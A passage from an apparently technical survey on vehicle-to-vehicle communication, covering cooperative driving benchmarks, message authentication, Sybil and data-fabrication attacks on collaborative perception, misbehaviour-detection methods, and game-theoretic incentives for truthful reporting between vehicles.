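| TCP, one vehicle at a time | 73.7 | 50% |
| CoDriving, shared perception | 74.1 | 57% |
| Rules based on traffic norms | 78.4 | 72% |
| CoLMDriver, negotiation | 88.5 | 80% |

The simple rules did better than shared perception, and at intersections they did as well as negotiation, with both succeeding in 72 per cent of tasks. Negotiation helped most in lane changes, where it raised the success rate from 25 to 50 per cent. This fits the earlier point that traffic rules help least where they don't clearly settle who should go first.

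Negotiation helped CoLMDriver only when it was limited to a small group of vehicles, even though the tests involved at most eight. Without negotiation, CoLMDriver succeeded in 13 per cent of tasks. When all the vehicles negotiated, it succeeded in none, because they kept stopping and covered only a tenth of their routes. When only vehicles whose paths might conflict negotiated, success rose to 65 per cent, and adding the evaluator's feedback raised it to 80 per cent.

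Negotiations can also stall when each vehicle proposes one plan and sticks to it. *CoLMIN* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) has the vehicles consider several plans in each round and keep the best so far, for up to a fixed number of rounds. It reports a 13 per cent higher success rate in lane changes.

### Messages in training but not on the road

Vehicles may not need a radio to get some of the benefit of communication. *Unifying Agent Interaction and World Information for Multi-agent Coordination* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of a system in MetaDrive, another driving simulator. In the first, vehicles still exchange messages after training. In the second, they exchange messages only during training, when the network learns to reconstruct those messages and the wider state of traffic from each vehicle's own observations. After training, each vehicle relies on that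 reconstruction.

At an intersection with eight vehicles, the version with messages succeeded in 98.3 per cent of cases and the one without in 97.1. An older method, MAPPO, which never uses messages, reached 97.7. The differences between methods became clear only with more vehicles:

| Vehicles | With messages | Messages in training only | MAPPO, no messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 99.1% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
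| 48 | 91.0% | 86.6% | 33.5% |

Most of the advantage over MAPPO therefore remained when the vehicles stopped sending messages. The results varied so much between training runs that the remaining difference of 4.4 points may be due to chance.

Vehicles that train together can learn conventions, much as a Dec-POMDP planner fixes all policies in advance. But this works only for information that affects a vehicle's own observations. If A's sensors record the same van whether or not a pedestrian is behind it, no training can teach A to tell whether one is there today. The intersection task tests coordination between vehicles more than it tests hidden hazards, so it doesn't show how much B's report would help.

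### Sharing without memory

Saifullah and Palmer (2025), in *Multi-Agent Coordination in Autonomous Vehicle Routing*, studied route choice, a slower kind of decision. They simulated 15 to 55 vehicles on a network of 86 junctions, with 6 or 20 obstacles that each blocked a junction for ten seconds. A vehicle that met an obstacle could broadcast the obstacle's location.

| What vehicles do | Average travel time | Route changes per vehicle |
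|---|---|---|
| No obstacles | 19.4 s | 0 |
| Wait, without communicating | 36.2 s | 0 |
| Communicate, then wait | 36.8 s | 3.1 |
| Communicate and reroute, no memory | 105.0 s | 9.8 |
| Communicate and remember | 32.2 s | 1.6 |
| Communicate, remember and reroute when blocked | 32.6 s | 1.7 |

Communication alone saved no time on average, since a vehicle that received a report of an obstacle still drove up to it and waited. Rerouting without memory almost tripled the travel time. A vehicle turned away from one obstacle, met a second, and then chose a route back to the first because it had no record of it. Vehicles that stored every reported obstacle avoided these loops.

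The size of the effect depends on the set-up. Vehicles turned back after waiting eight seconds at obstacles that would often have cleared two seconds later. Those with memory stored obstacles indefinitely, so they detoured around junctions that were already clear. Remembering cut the average travel time by only 11 per cent compared with waiting without communicating. The latest message is not enough by itself, because vehicles that relied on it alone drove in loops.

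### Evidence from real roads

These closed-loop results all come from simulations. Hu and colleagues find that evaluation in the wider literature, too, is still concentrated in simulation, curated benchmarks and offline tests. They add that coordination based on large pretrained models has no verifiable real-time safety guarantees in open traffic.

Simulated tests often favour sharing by design. The benchmark in *Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026), for example, includes extra junctions with blocked views and unpredictable pedestrians. This is a sensible way to test whether a system can use shared information, but it doesn't show how often that information would matter on an ordinary trip.

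The best-known real-world datasets test perception. DAIR-V2X, published in 2022, combines recordings from cars and roadside sensors in China. V2V4Real, from 2023, contains recordings from two cars driving together in Ohio. On V2V4Real, combining both cars' lidar data raised average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, from about 40 to about 65 per cent. That is strong evidence that a second view helps a car detect objects, but the detections were not used to brake or steer a car.

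Open-loop planning tests on such recordings can also penalize a planner for responding to shared information. Suppose a human driver couldn't see a pedestrian, drove past at normal speed and happened not to hit them. A planner that brakes because of B's report deviates from the recorded drive, and the test counts that as an error.

Field trials have mostly involved human drivers. Starting in 2012, the US Department of Transportation ran a trial with about 2,800 vehicles in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in which V2V radios triggered warnings to some of the drivers. The trial tested whether equipment from different makers worked together and how people responded to the warnings.

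Road tests of cruise control give more direct evidence that V2V can improve automated driving. In tests published in 2014, Vicente Milanés and colleagues drove four cars in a line. With ordinary adaptive cruise control, which uses only a car's own sensors, changes in speed grew from each car to the next. When the cars also received speed data by radio, the changes shrank. The radio prevented the chain reaction described earlier, but the tests covered only cars following each other in one lane, which is far simpler than a junction.

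### Driverless cars that manage without a channel

The strongest evidence against the need for sharing is that driverless taxis already operate without it. Waymo's cars drive with their own sensors and a detailed map. A December 2024 study by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re covered 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than for human drivers over the same distance. Waymo had an interest in the result, but the differences are large. However, Waymo said in 2020 that its cars do share some information, uploading road changes they detect for the rest of the fleet to use. Like Volvo's warnings, these updates suit lasting changes such as a closed lane rather than brief hazards such as a child at the kerb.

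The V2Xverse recordings also suggest this, since only 2.3 per cent of the causes of braking were outside the vehicle's own view. If one good view is nearly always enough, premise 1 overstates how much of the difficulty of driving comes from private information.

However, the Swiss Re comparison is with human drivers, who also have a single view and are sometimes distracted or drunk. It doesn't show how many of the remaining collisions a second view could prevent. A car can also compensate for a blocked view by slowing down, which is safer but makes the trip take longer.

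Suppose A brakes at 7 metres per second squared after a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. From 50 km/h, it needs 18 metres to stop. If a pedestrian steps out 10 metres ahead, A hits them at about 38 km/h, even if its sensors detect them at once. To stop in time using only its own view, A would have to drive no faster than 36 km/h, or 23 km/h if the pedestrian appears 5 metres ahead. If B reported the pedestrian one second earlier, A would still be 24 metres away and could stop. In the Santa Monica collision, the Waymo car couldn't stop in time even though it was travelling at only about 27 km/h.

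Better sensors on A can't solve this, because the van blocks them all. Sensors also can't measure what another driver has decided but not yet done, so two cars with a clear view of each other may still both wait or both go. In these cases A can slow down, accept more risk or get information from elsewhere. It can get that information only if a vehicle or roadside unit with a better view is there and has a compatible radio.

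## Messages that are forged, faulty or false

Sharing helps only if vehicles can rely on the reports they receive (premise 5). Ordinary errors in position and timing make a report less reliable, but vehicle C's report could also show a clear kerb where a pedestrian is standing. An outsider might have forged the message, an attacker might control C, or mud might cover its camera.

A vehicle needs to know who sent a message, whether anyone altered it on the way, and whether it is true. Cryptography largely settles the first two questions but not the third.

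### Signatures and pseudonyms

*Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, a 2026 paper, describes the system that secures V2X messages in North America. Vehicles sign their messages under the standard IEEE 1609.2, with certificates from the Security Credential Management System (SCMS). *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026) treats a valid signature as a condition for acting on a message at all. The check works as follows:

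1. An authority enrols B and issues it certificates. Each contains a public key and the authority's signature, and B keeps the matching private key secret.
2. B computes a signature from the message and its private key, and attaches it.
3. A checks the authority's signature on the certificate, then uses the public key to check B's signature on the message.

If anyone changes even one bit of the message, the last check fails. An outsider without a certificate can't produce a valid signature. The time stamp and the certificate's expiry date let A reject old messages that someone has recorded and resent.

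If a car always used the same certificate, anyone with a few radio receivers could follow it around town. Vehicles therefore switch between *pseudonym certificates*, which are short-lived and contain no lasting identity. The European Union's counterpart, the C-ITS Security Credential Management System, works on the same principle. A valid signature shows A that an enrolled vehicle sent the message, but not which one.

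A valid signature gives no evidence that a message is true. If an attacker controls the sending vehicle, C, or C's sensor is broken, C's false report still has a valid signature. An authority that finds out can exclude C. *CATS* (2025) describes a scheme in which pseudonyms work only with regular activation codes, which the authority can withhold. Excluding C protects vehicles that meet it later, but the vehicle receiving the report, A, has to decide now whether to brake.

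### What one false report does to A's belief

B has correctly detected the pedestrian, so A's belief is 0.67. C then reports that the kerb is clear. If A trusts C fully, it multiplies its odds by $0.1/0.95$ and its belief falls to 0.17.

Now let A allow a 20 per cent chance that C always reports "clear", whatever is at the kerb. The two likelihoods become

$$P(\text{clear} \mid \text{pedestrian}) = 0.8 \times 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.28$$

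$$P(\text{clear} \mid \text{no pedestrian}) = 0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 = 0.96$$

The likelihood ratio is then 0.29 instead of 0.11, and A's belief falls only to 0.37. The calculation is the same whether the sender is lying or its camera is covered in mud, although a liar can time a false report to do the most harm.

Distrust also weakens honest reports. If A has heard nothing from B, an honest "clear" from C lowers A's belief from 0.1 to 0.012 if A trusts C fully, but only to 0.031 with 20 per cent doubt. Under the penalties of 5 for braking and 100 for a collision, this doubt reduces the value of C's report from 3.3 to 1.7. At 40 per cent doubt, the report has no value, because A should brake whatever C sends.

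Doubt about the sender matters even more when a warning concerns a rare danger. At the quiet kerb, with penalties of 1 and 10,000, a fully trusted detection is just enough to make braking worthwhile. If A's estimate of the chance that the sender always reports a pedestrian is above about 4 per cent, A should drive on despite the warning.

A cautious designer could let reports make A more careful but never less careful than its own view requires. A liar could then cause needless stops but couldn't get A to drive past the van. A could still act on genuine warnings at the quiet kerb. Sharing would no longer help at the van, however, because A brakes there by default and only a "clear" report could change that.

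### One vehicle with many names

A vehicle needs a supply of valid certificates to switch pseudonyms, and it can misuse them to pose as several vehicles at once (a *Sybil attack*). *A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) lists this misuse among the threats it addresses.

With penalties of 1 and 10,000, one false "clear" message can't outweigh B's detection, but five can if A trusts them fully and treats them as independent. C can send all five under different pseudonyms.

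A is much safer if it allows for the possibility that the five reports share a source. With a 20 per cent chance that one liar sent them all, A's belief falls only to 0.33, and it never drops below 0.31, however many "clear" reports arrive. After the second report, each further one raises A's belief slightly, because honest sensors would occasionally raise a false alarm, so a longer run of unanimous reports is more likely to have come from a liar.

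Physical evidence can expose a Sybil attack. *Sybil-TraceGuard* (2026) notes that all the invented vehicles transmit from a single radio chip. Issuing fewer certificates that are valid at the same time would also help, but it would make vehicles easier to track. Pseudonyms also prevent A from connecting C with false reports that C sent under an earlier one.

### False data in collaborative perception

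*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023; presented at USENIX Security 2024) is the best-known early study of targeted attacks on shared lidar data. The attacker controls one vehicle in the group and has valid keys, so it can falsify data before signing it. It can't break the cryptography or control every vehicle nearby. It aims to make an object appear or disappear at a chosen place in another car's view.

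In simulated traffic, the attacks on shared sensor data and features succeeded in at least 86 per cent of cases. The researchers also recorded data from three real cars at a test site and replayed them with the attacks added. In one scenario the driving software stopped for a car that didn't exist, and in another it failed to give way to a real one and reported a collision.

Results differed for object lists. The receiver accepted an invented object 99 per cent of the time, but leaving a real object off a list hid it in only 0.3 per cent of cases. The receiver kept every object that any vehicle listed, so one accurate list was enough to keep a real object in view. Such a receiver ignores evidence that an object is absent, which protects it from false reports that the road is clear but also prevents it from using true ones.

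Sharing with an attacker can be worse than not sharing. In *Among Us*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2023) found that a car that merged features from five honest partners had an average precision of 81.3, compared with 63.5 for a car on its own. When one of the five partners was malicious, the sharing car's score dropped to 39.7.

More recent attacks are harder to notice. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) studied small falsifications that look like ordinary measurement errors but add up over time. Existing defences detected fewer than 13 per cent of them. In closed-loop simulation, one type of attack caused needless braking in 75 per cent of scenarios and another raised the risk of a collision in 40 per cent. A new check that focuses on the objects most relevant to safety detected 58 to 84 per cent of the falsifications, with a false-alarm rate of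 5 per cent.

*SafeCoop* (2025) also measured driving performance. Vehicles that collaborated did better than those that didn't. Malicious messages seriously reduced performance, and filtering the messages recovered part of the loss.

### Plausibility and conflicting maps

*Misbehaviour detection* means checking whether a correctly signed message is physically plausible and agrees with other evidence. The simplest checks need only the received messages and known physical limits. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres between messages a tenth of a second apart, so a jump of 10 metres would imply a speed of 360 km/h. A receiving car can also reject claims that a vehicle is 2 kilometres away when its radio reaches only a few hundred metres, or that two vehicles are in the same spot.

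These checks take almost no time and don't depend on how many senders are honest. But they can't expose C's lie, because an empty kerb is always plausible.

To test such a claim, A needs another view of the same place. Zhang, Jin and colleagues propose a method called Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), in which every vehicle shares a map that marks each area as free, occupied or unknown. A then makes two comparisons:

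1. It looks for places that one vehicle marks as free and another as occupied.
2. It merges the maps and compares them with the objects it has detected. An object in a free area may be an invention, and an occupied area with no object may mean that someone has hidden one.

The abstract gives a detection rate of 91.5 per cent with 3 per cent false alarms, but the results for individual attacks range from 81 to 84 per cent. The false alarm rate is about 12 percentage points higher for pedestrians than for vehicles, because small errors in the maps can be as large as a person. Each map is about 10 kilobytes, so eight vehicles each sending ten maps a second would overload a 6 Mbit/s channel.

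CAD works only if at least one honest vehicle can see the disputed spot. B can see the kerb, so A would detect that B and C disagree. Zhang and colleagues suggest a majority vote, but here the vote is one against one, so A still couldn't tell which was right.

### Looking for a group that agrees

Methods for shared features usually start from the receiver's own view. Li, Fang and colleagues call theirs ROBOSAC:

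1. A runs its detector on its own data alone.
2. It picks a random group of senders, merges their features with its own and runs the detector again.
3. If the two results are similar enough, A uses the merged one. Otherwise it tries another group.

If a share $\eta$ of senders is malicious, a group of $g$ contains no attacker with probability $(1-\eta)^g$. To find such a group with probability $p$, A needs at most

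$$K = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(1-p)}{\ln\left[1-(1-\eta)^g\right]} \right\rceil$$

attempts. With 20 per cent attackers, three partners and 99 per cent certainty, $K$ is 7. With 80 per cent attackers, finding even one honest partner can take 21. Each attempt takes 27 milliseconds, so seven take up nearly all of the 200 milliseconds between frames in the test data, though the average was only 2.3 attempts.

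The formula overestimates the chance of success for small groups because it assumes that each sender is drawn independently. With one attacker among five senders, a random group of four has a 20 per cent chance of containing no attackers, but the formula gives 41 per cent. Nine attempts, the number calculated from the formula, should therefore find an attacker-free group in 87 per cent of cases rather than 99, which is close to the 89 per cent that Li and colleagues measured.

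With one attacker among five partners, ROBOSAC raised average precision from 39.7 to 77.3. It assumes that the share of attackers is fixed, and known or estimated beforehand, and that A's own view is sound. The last assumption is a problem in the van example because A's own data contain no pedestrian, so B's true detection also counts as a disagreement. A must tolerate some disagreement to benefit from B, and the same tolerance may let through a single false object.

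*CP-Guard* (Hu, Tao and colleagues, 2024) doesn't require A to know the share of attackers. A splits the senders into two halves and compares each half's merged result with its own view. It accepts a half that agrees and splits one that doesn't, until it has isolated the attackers. Finding one attacker among 16 senders takes 8 checks, compared with 16 when checking each sender separately. Splitting is wasteful when most senders are malicious. For example, finding four attackers among five senders also takes 8 checks. Averaged over different shares of attackers, CP-Guard needed 6.7 checks and ROBOSAC 7.1. CP-Guard never needed more than 8, while ROBOSAC once needed 46.

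CP-Guard's results also show that a car can lose most of the benefit of sharing if it rejects too many senders. In a test of labelling each part of a map of the scene, a car on its own scored 37.1. With a well-chosen threshold for agreement, the defended system scored 39.3 under attack. When the threshold was too lenient, the system let attackers through and scored 26.0. A threshold that was too strict made it reject honest senders as well, and it scored 37.5.

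*CP-Guard+* (2025) checks the features themselves, so A doesn't have to run its detector on each group, but the method needs training examples of attacks.

### Checks across time

*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses the blocked-view problem. Its method gives a disagreement less weight where A's own view is poor, so B's detection behind the van doesn't count heavily against B. To compensate, it checks whether objects in those areas have moved plausibly over the last five frames. A neural network trained on normal motion reconstructs each object's path, and a large error suggests that the object was invented. A statistical test then combines both kinds of evidence while limiting false accusations.

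The whole check takes 26 milliseconds per frame. Tao and colleagues tested it against an attack by two malicious vehicles on the victim's blind areas. GCP reached an average precision of 76.6, compared with 67.2 for CP-Guard, 68.1 for ROBOSAC and 64.1 for a car on its own. Against three attackers that sent false data more often, CP-Guard and ROBOSAC both did worse than a car on its own. With no attackers, GCP lowered precision by about 2 points because it sometimes rejected genuine data.

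Tao and colleagues concede that the check might miss false information that drifts slowly and consistently. The small falsifications in the 2026 study by Zhang, Zhang and Mao are of this kind, although that study didn't test GCP.

A's own sensors can also be under attack, so *All Vehicles Can Lie* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the last trustworthy frame as the reference instead of A's current view. Detections from consecutive frames normally have a similarity of about 0.8, but under attack it rarely exceeds 0.3. The paper's method, PRBI, divides all vehicles into two groups in each frame, puts the most suspicious ones together, and compares each group's result with the reference.

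PRBI also estimates how many vehicles are malicious. If $k$ of $n$ vehicles are malicious, $2^{n-k} - 1$ of the $2^n - 1$ possible groups contain no attacker, so a random group is free of attackers with probability about $2^{-k}$. If a quarter of the checks find no attacker, there are probably two attackers.

With five vehicles, the method needed 2.5 checks per frame and settled in about four frames. It took about 100 frames with 15 vehicles and up to 500 with 20, which is 100 seconds at five frames a second. A would have left the junction long before then. The method also assumes that the first frame is correct and that at least one vehicle is honest.

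### One lie among many true reports

All these methods can miss a sender that sends false data about one object and reports the rest correctly. If one of the 20 objects on C's list is invented, 95 per cent of the list is still true. *Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (2025) describes a system that gives each sender and each object a trust score from 0 to 1, and C's many correct reports keep its score high.

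Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths*, add a separate score for each pair of sender and object. Their system, SABER, works in four steps:

1. It keeps an overall trust score for each sender, as MATE does.
2. It looks for pairs in which the sender repeatedly omits an object that others report, or reports one that others don't.
3. It compares these pairs with the other vehicles' reports, giving more weight to a contradiction when those reports are clear.
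4. It caps the sender's overall score at its lowest pair score, so correct reports about other objects can't make up for the lie.

The comparison leaves out the sender's own reports. Including them lets a false report support itself, which is another case of counting the same evidence twice. When the researchers did include them, the detection rate for attackers that hid an object fell from 90 to 6 per cent at the same threshold.

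The table shows how often the systems flagged an attacker that lied about one object and, in brackets, the share of honest vehicles they flagged.

| What the vehicles share | Lie | ROBOSAC | MATE | SABER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object lists | hides an object | not tested | 97% (15%) | 90% (3%) |
| Object lists | invents an object | not tested | 11% (10%) | 100% (6%) |
| Features | hides an object | 4–5% (3–4%) | 77–97% (26–27%) | 49–86% (1–2%) |
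| Features | invents an object | about 2% (2%) | 27–34% (21%) | 56–88% (1%) |

MATE detected more of the attackers that hid an object, but it also marked up to a quarter of honest vehicles as untrustworthy. SABER's rates were lower with shared features partly because the test also counted attacks that failed to change the target object.

These results come from attacks that lasted ten frames. With object lists, SABER became much better at detecting invented objects between the seventh and tenth frame. Ten frames take one second at ten frames a second, and A travels 14 metres in that second at 50 km/h, which is too far if a child is about to step out. Liu and colleagues don't guarantee detection if an attacker lies only briefly or keeps switching targets. With only one honest witness, a dispute between two equally trusted senders can remain unresolved, as it does between B and C.

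| Method | What has to be honest or sound | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility checks | nothing beyond A's own clock and position | almost none |
| CAD | A's own map and one honest vehicle that sees the spot | 92 ms |
| ROBOSAC | A's own view; a fixed share of attackers | up to 7 attempts of 27 ms in the example |
| CP-Guard | A's own view; any share of attackers | at most 8 checks for five senders |
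| GCP | A's own view, where it is clear | 26 ms per frame |
| PRBI | the first frame and at least one vehicle | 2.5 checks per frame, over 4 to 500 frames |
| SABER | A's processing and enough honest witnesses for each object | several frames of false reports |

Premise 5 is therefore most plausible on busy roads, where several honest vehicles see the same place. It is least plausible when only B can see behind the van, which is also when B's report is most useful.

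### Doubt and the size of the planning problem

Once A doubts C, it needs a belief about C as well as about the pedestrian. After B's detection and C's "clear", with 20 per cent doubt about C, the four possibilities have these probabilities:

| | C is reliable | C always reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 0.11 | 0.26 |
| No pedestrian | 0.50 | 0.13 |

C is unreliable with probability 0.71 if there is a pedestrian and 0.21 if there isn't, so A can't reduce this table to one number for the pedestrian and another for C. When A later gets a clear view of the kerb, it can also update its estimate of C's reliability.

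If each of $N$ senders may be reliable or not, the number of hidden states grows by a factor of up to $2^N$. In the earlier example of three vehicles, a million joint states become 8 million. For twenty senders, the factor is more than a million.

A can avoid this growth by keeping one number per sender for each possible scene, provided the scene stays the same and senders err independently. This method stops being exact once the scene changes, because A then has to evaluate all the senders' past reports against the same uncertain history. Assuming a limit on the number of unreliable senders helps more. If at most two of twenty are unreliable, there are 211 combinations instead of 1,048,576. The assumption that most senders are reliable also makes their reports more useful.

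Doubt about the senders also breaks a requirement of Liu and Zhang's quasi-polynomial planning result, which is that different beliefs predict noticeably different observations. If $N$ senders can each report "pedestrian" or "clear", there are $2^N$ possible sets of reports. But there are $2 \times 2^N$ hidden states, because each sender may be reliable or unreliable and the kerb may be empty or occupied. Some different beliefs must therefore predict exactly the same reports, so $\gamma$ is zero and the guarantee no longer applies. A trusted view of the kerb could help to restore the guarantee, but the van blocks A's view.

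Lies weaken the argument more than faults do. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that B always reports "pedestrian" and the same chance that C always reports "clear". If the cause is a sensor fault that no vehicle knows about, B has as much reason as A to doubt B's sensor. All three vehicles then have the same information and the same belief, 0.11, so they still face a single-agent problem, though with more states.

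If any false report would be a lie, an honest B knows its own report is sincere and doubts only C's, so its belief is 0.37. An honest C doubts only B's report, so its belief is 0.04. A doubts both reports, and its belief stays at 0.11. If the threshold for braking is 0.05, A should brake according to B's belief but drive on according to C's, even though all three vehicles have received the same messages.

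The MPOMDP assumes a single belief based on everyone's observations, and no such belief exists if a vehicle might be lying. The vehicles must then plan with private information, even if they exchange messages. They can't be treated as a single agent, so premise 3 depends on premise 5.

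## Vehicles with interests of their own

Vehicle B may send a false report even if no one has hacked it and its camera works. B is waiting to turn across A's lane, so it can go sooner if A brakes. If B's passenger is in a hurry, or if A belongs to a rival taxi fleet, B has a motive to report a pedestrian who isn't there, which puts Premise 5 in doubt.

### Separate goals at one junction

A Dec-POMDP can't represent this conflict because A and B share a single reward, so a false report lowers B's reward as much as A's. A POSG can, because B has its own reward, which can include its gain from A's delay. Even complete and honest sharing doesn't turn a POSG into an MPOMDP. With such sharing, A and B would agree on whether there is a pedestrian but still disagree about who should go first, so premise 3 fails as well.

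Suppose A and B reach the junction together with these rewards (A's first, then B's):

| | B waits | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| **A waits** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |
| **A goes** | 3, 1 | −100, −100 |

In a *Nash equilibrium* the vehicles choose independently, and neither gains by changing only its own policy. "A goes, B waits" and "A waits, B goes" both qualify, but each vehicle prefers a different one. In a third equilibrium, each goes with probability of about 0.029. Both then wait in 94 per cent of meetings and collide in about one in 1,200, and each receives an average reward of 0.03.

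A *correlated equilibrium* adds a shared random signal that recommends an action to each vehicle. No vehicle gains by disobeying its recommendation if the others obey theirs. A traffic light that favours A and B equally often meets this condition and gives each vehicle an average reward of 2. In the weaker *coarse* correlated equilibrium, a vehicle must decide whether to obey before it receives the recommendation. This is less useful on the road because a vehicle can see the light and then ignore it.

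### Why B's warning becomes worthless

Economists call a message *cheap talk* if it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, doesn't bind the sender and can't be verified. Suppose B's only payoff is a gain of 2 whenever A brakes. An honest report from B was worth about 3.3 to A when the penalties were 5 for braking and 100 for a collision.

If A believed B, B would report a pedestrian every time. A can work this out, so the report leaves A's belief at 0.1. A brakes every time, and the whole 3.3 is lost. A cleverer code wouldn't help, because if two messages led A to act differently, B would always send the one that made A brake.

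This outcome suits B, which gains 2 at every meeting instead of the 0.27 it would average with honest reports. But A loses more than B gains, so both could be better off if B could sell A reports it could believe.

Lost trust is more dangerous when A would normally drive on. If the prior probability of a pedestrian is 0.03, driving on has an average penalty of 3, which is less than the penalty for braking. If B always warns, A ignores the warnings and drives on even when B has detected a pedestrian.

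Agents whose interests partly align can still share some information. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows a number and a receiver who chooses an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, the sender reveals only which of several ranges contains the number. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the sender's preferences and its own become more similar.

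Suppose A is willing to wait up to 10 seconds for B, depending on the length of the queue behind B, which only B can see. A's ideal wait is equally likely to be anywhere in that range, and B always wants A to wait half a second longer than that ideal. Each vehicle's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual wait and the one it wants. A can't trust an exact figure, because B would inflate it. But B can credibly report whether A's ideal wait is "under 1.3 seconds", "1.3 to 4.7" or "over 4.7", and A responds by waiting 0.7, 3 or 7.3 seconds. B has no reason to exaggerate, because a higher answer would make A's wait at least as far from what B wants as the honest answer would. If B wanted 2.5 seconds more instead of half a second, A could learn nothing from B's report.

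At the van, B's honest report that the kerb is clear lowers A's cost by 3.84 on average and raises B's by 2. B therefore reports honestly only if it weights A's costs more than 52 per cent as heavily as its own. Concern for the pedestrian doesn't make B more honest, because it gives B another reason to make A brake.

B's driving can be more credible than its messages. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) distinguishes cheap talk from signalling, in which sending a message reduces the sender's payoff by an amount that depends on the sender's type. Suppose B is driving towards A, and slowing down on a clear road would reduce B's payoff by 3. B wouldn't slow down there for a gain of 2. If there is a pedestrian, B has to slow down anyway, so the signal doesn't reduce its payoff any further.

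### True warnings can backfire

A team can always ignore information that doesn't help it, but when drivers have separate goals, even true warnings can make matters worse. *Adverse Effects of V2V Adoption on Road Safety* (Liu, Brown and Paarporn, 2026) models drivers who choose between careful and reckless driving. Equipped cars display a warning only when an accident has happened. A driver who sees no warning infers that the road is safer, so they drive recklessly at levels of risk that would make an unequipped driver careful.

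Their formulas and example parameters give an accident probability of 0.230 if every car has V2V but the system shows no warnings. The probability rises to 0.238 if the system warns of 5 per cent of the accidents it detects, and falls to 0.212 if it warns of them all. They also prove that wider adoption never increases accidents if the designer chooses the best rate of warnings at each level of adoption. In their example, the best choice is to show no warnings while few cars have V2V and to show all of them once more cars have it.

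### Audits against logged sensor data

An auditor could compare B's reports with the data its sensors recorded. If the auditor catches a false report with probability $q$ and the fine is $F$, B has no incentive to lie once the expected fine, $qF$, exceeds its gain from lying. With a gain of 2 and $q = 0.05$, the fine must exceed 40 to deter B, which is eight times A's penalty for braking. If the auditor caught half of all false reports, a fine just above 4 would be enough.

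No fine can deter a lie that the auditor can never detect. *Gaming-Resistant Insurance Contracts for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proves a result of this kind for insurance. Its suggested remedies include better verification and no longer accepting the kind of report that allows the lie. For vehicles, that could mean accepting signed sensor data but not an unsupported claim that a pedestrian is present.

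A third of B's honest detections are false alarms, so an auditor who compares warnings with what was really at the kerb will sometimes fine an honest vehicle. If only false warnings carry a fine, it has to be above 40.5 to deter lies but below 120, because a larger fine would make B better off reporting a clear kerb even after detecting someone. Checking warnings against B's own log avoids this problem, provided that B's owner can't alter the log.

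Audits also cost money. *Signaling Game-based Misbehavior Inspection in V2I-enabled Highway Operations* (Wu, Jin and colleagues, 2018) studies vehicles that misreport their class to get into reserved lanes, and an operator that can inspect them at a cost. Inspections find nothing if everyone is honest. If an inspection costs 1 and a fine brings in 40, the operator makes money from inspecting only when more than one report in 40 is false. It may therefore have to commit to a fixed inspection rate. Another option is to fine repeat offenders more heavily. *A Reliable Vertical Federated Learning Framework for Traffic State Estimation* (2025) adds a penalty for traffic-data providers that fall short twice in a row.

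Even if audits caught every false report, B could still say nothing. Economists call this *verifiable disclosure*, which *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts with cheap talk because senders can withhold information but can't lie. B would prove every detection and stay silent when the kerb is clear. If A knows that B has a radio and a view of the kerb, A can infer from silence that the kerb is clear, so B hides nothing. But if there is more than a 40 per cent chance that B has no radio or no view, A should brake when it hears nothing, and B can hide a clear kerb by staying silent.

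### Liability and reputation

Ordinary liability is a weak deterrent against false warnings. If courts made B's owner pay for the harm from a needless stop, about 3.84, and caught one lie in twenty, the expected payment would be 0.19, far less than the gain of 2 from lying. Damages would have to be more than ten times the harm to deter the lie. Liability is better suited to false "clear" reports, because a collision leaves evidence and prompts an investigation.

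*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) notes in its review of earlier research that credibility can also come from reputation and repeated interaction. In the van example, however, A can't punish B by disbelieving it, because A then brakes, which is what B wants. A would have to punish B in some other way, such as by withholding honest reports when B needs them.

Suppose A and B meet repeatedly, and each is equally likely to have the better view. Honest exchange is then worth 0.8 more per meeting to each of them than no trust. If A always discovers a lie and never trusts B again, B should stay honest if it expects at least 2.5 more meetings. If A discovers only one lie in twenty, the threshold rises to 50 meetings. Two cars from different fleets rarely meet that often, so reputation would need a record that many vehicles share. Because vehicles change pseudonyms,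 only an authority that can link those pseudonyms could keep this record.

### Paying for priority and paying for facts

Payments work well when the private information is how much a vehicle values something. *Pay for Intersection Priority* (2020) simulates a junction where vehicles report the value of their time and compensate those they overtake in the queue. Vehicles always had an incentive to exaggerate without the payments, but with them a vehicle did best to report honestly as long as the others did. *Incentive-based Decentralized Routing for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles using Information Propagation* (2021) reports a similar result for route choice in a test with 160 vehicles.

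In *Coarse Preference Reporting in the Bottleneck Model* (Sakai and Kawase, 2026), vehicles report a preferred time slot for passing a bottleneck. Without a toll, they still had an incentive to misreport, however short the slots were. *A Vision for Trustworthy, Fair, and Efficient Socio-Technical Control using Karma Economies* (2025) describes charging users in credits instead of money. In one of its examples, priority lanes with a fifth of a highway's capacity are repeatedly allocated among drivers whose urgency changes over time and is known only to them.

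In these schemes, a vehicle that exaggerates pays more than the time it gains is worth to it. It is harder to use payments to get truthful reports about the kerb. Suppose A pays B a flat amount for every "clear" report. B gains 2 from A's braking whether or not a pedestrian is there, so it always reports a pedestrian if the payment is below 2 and always reports a clear kerb if the payment is above 2. No flat payment gives B a reason to report truthfully in both cases.

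A payment can work if B also bears part of the loss from a collision. If B loses 10 when A hits someone after a "clear" report, any payment between 2.12 and 8.67 makes honesty B's best choice. At the lowest payment, A pays 1.83 on average and keeps about 1.5 of the original 3.3.

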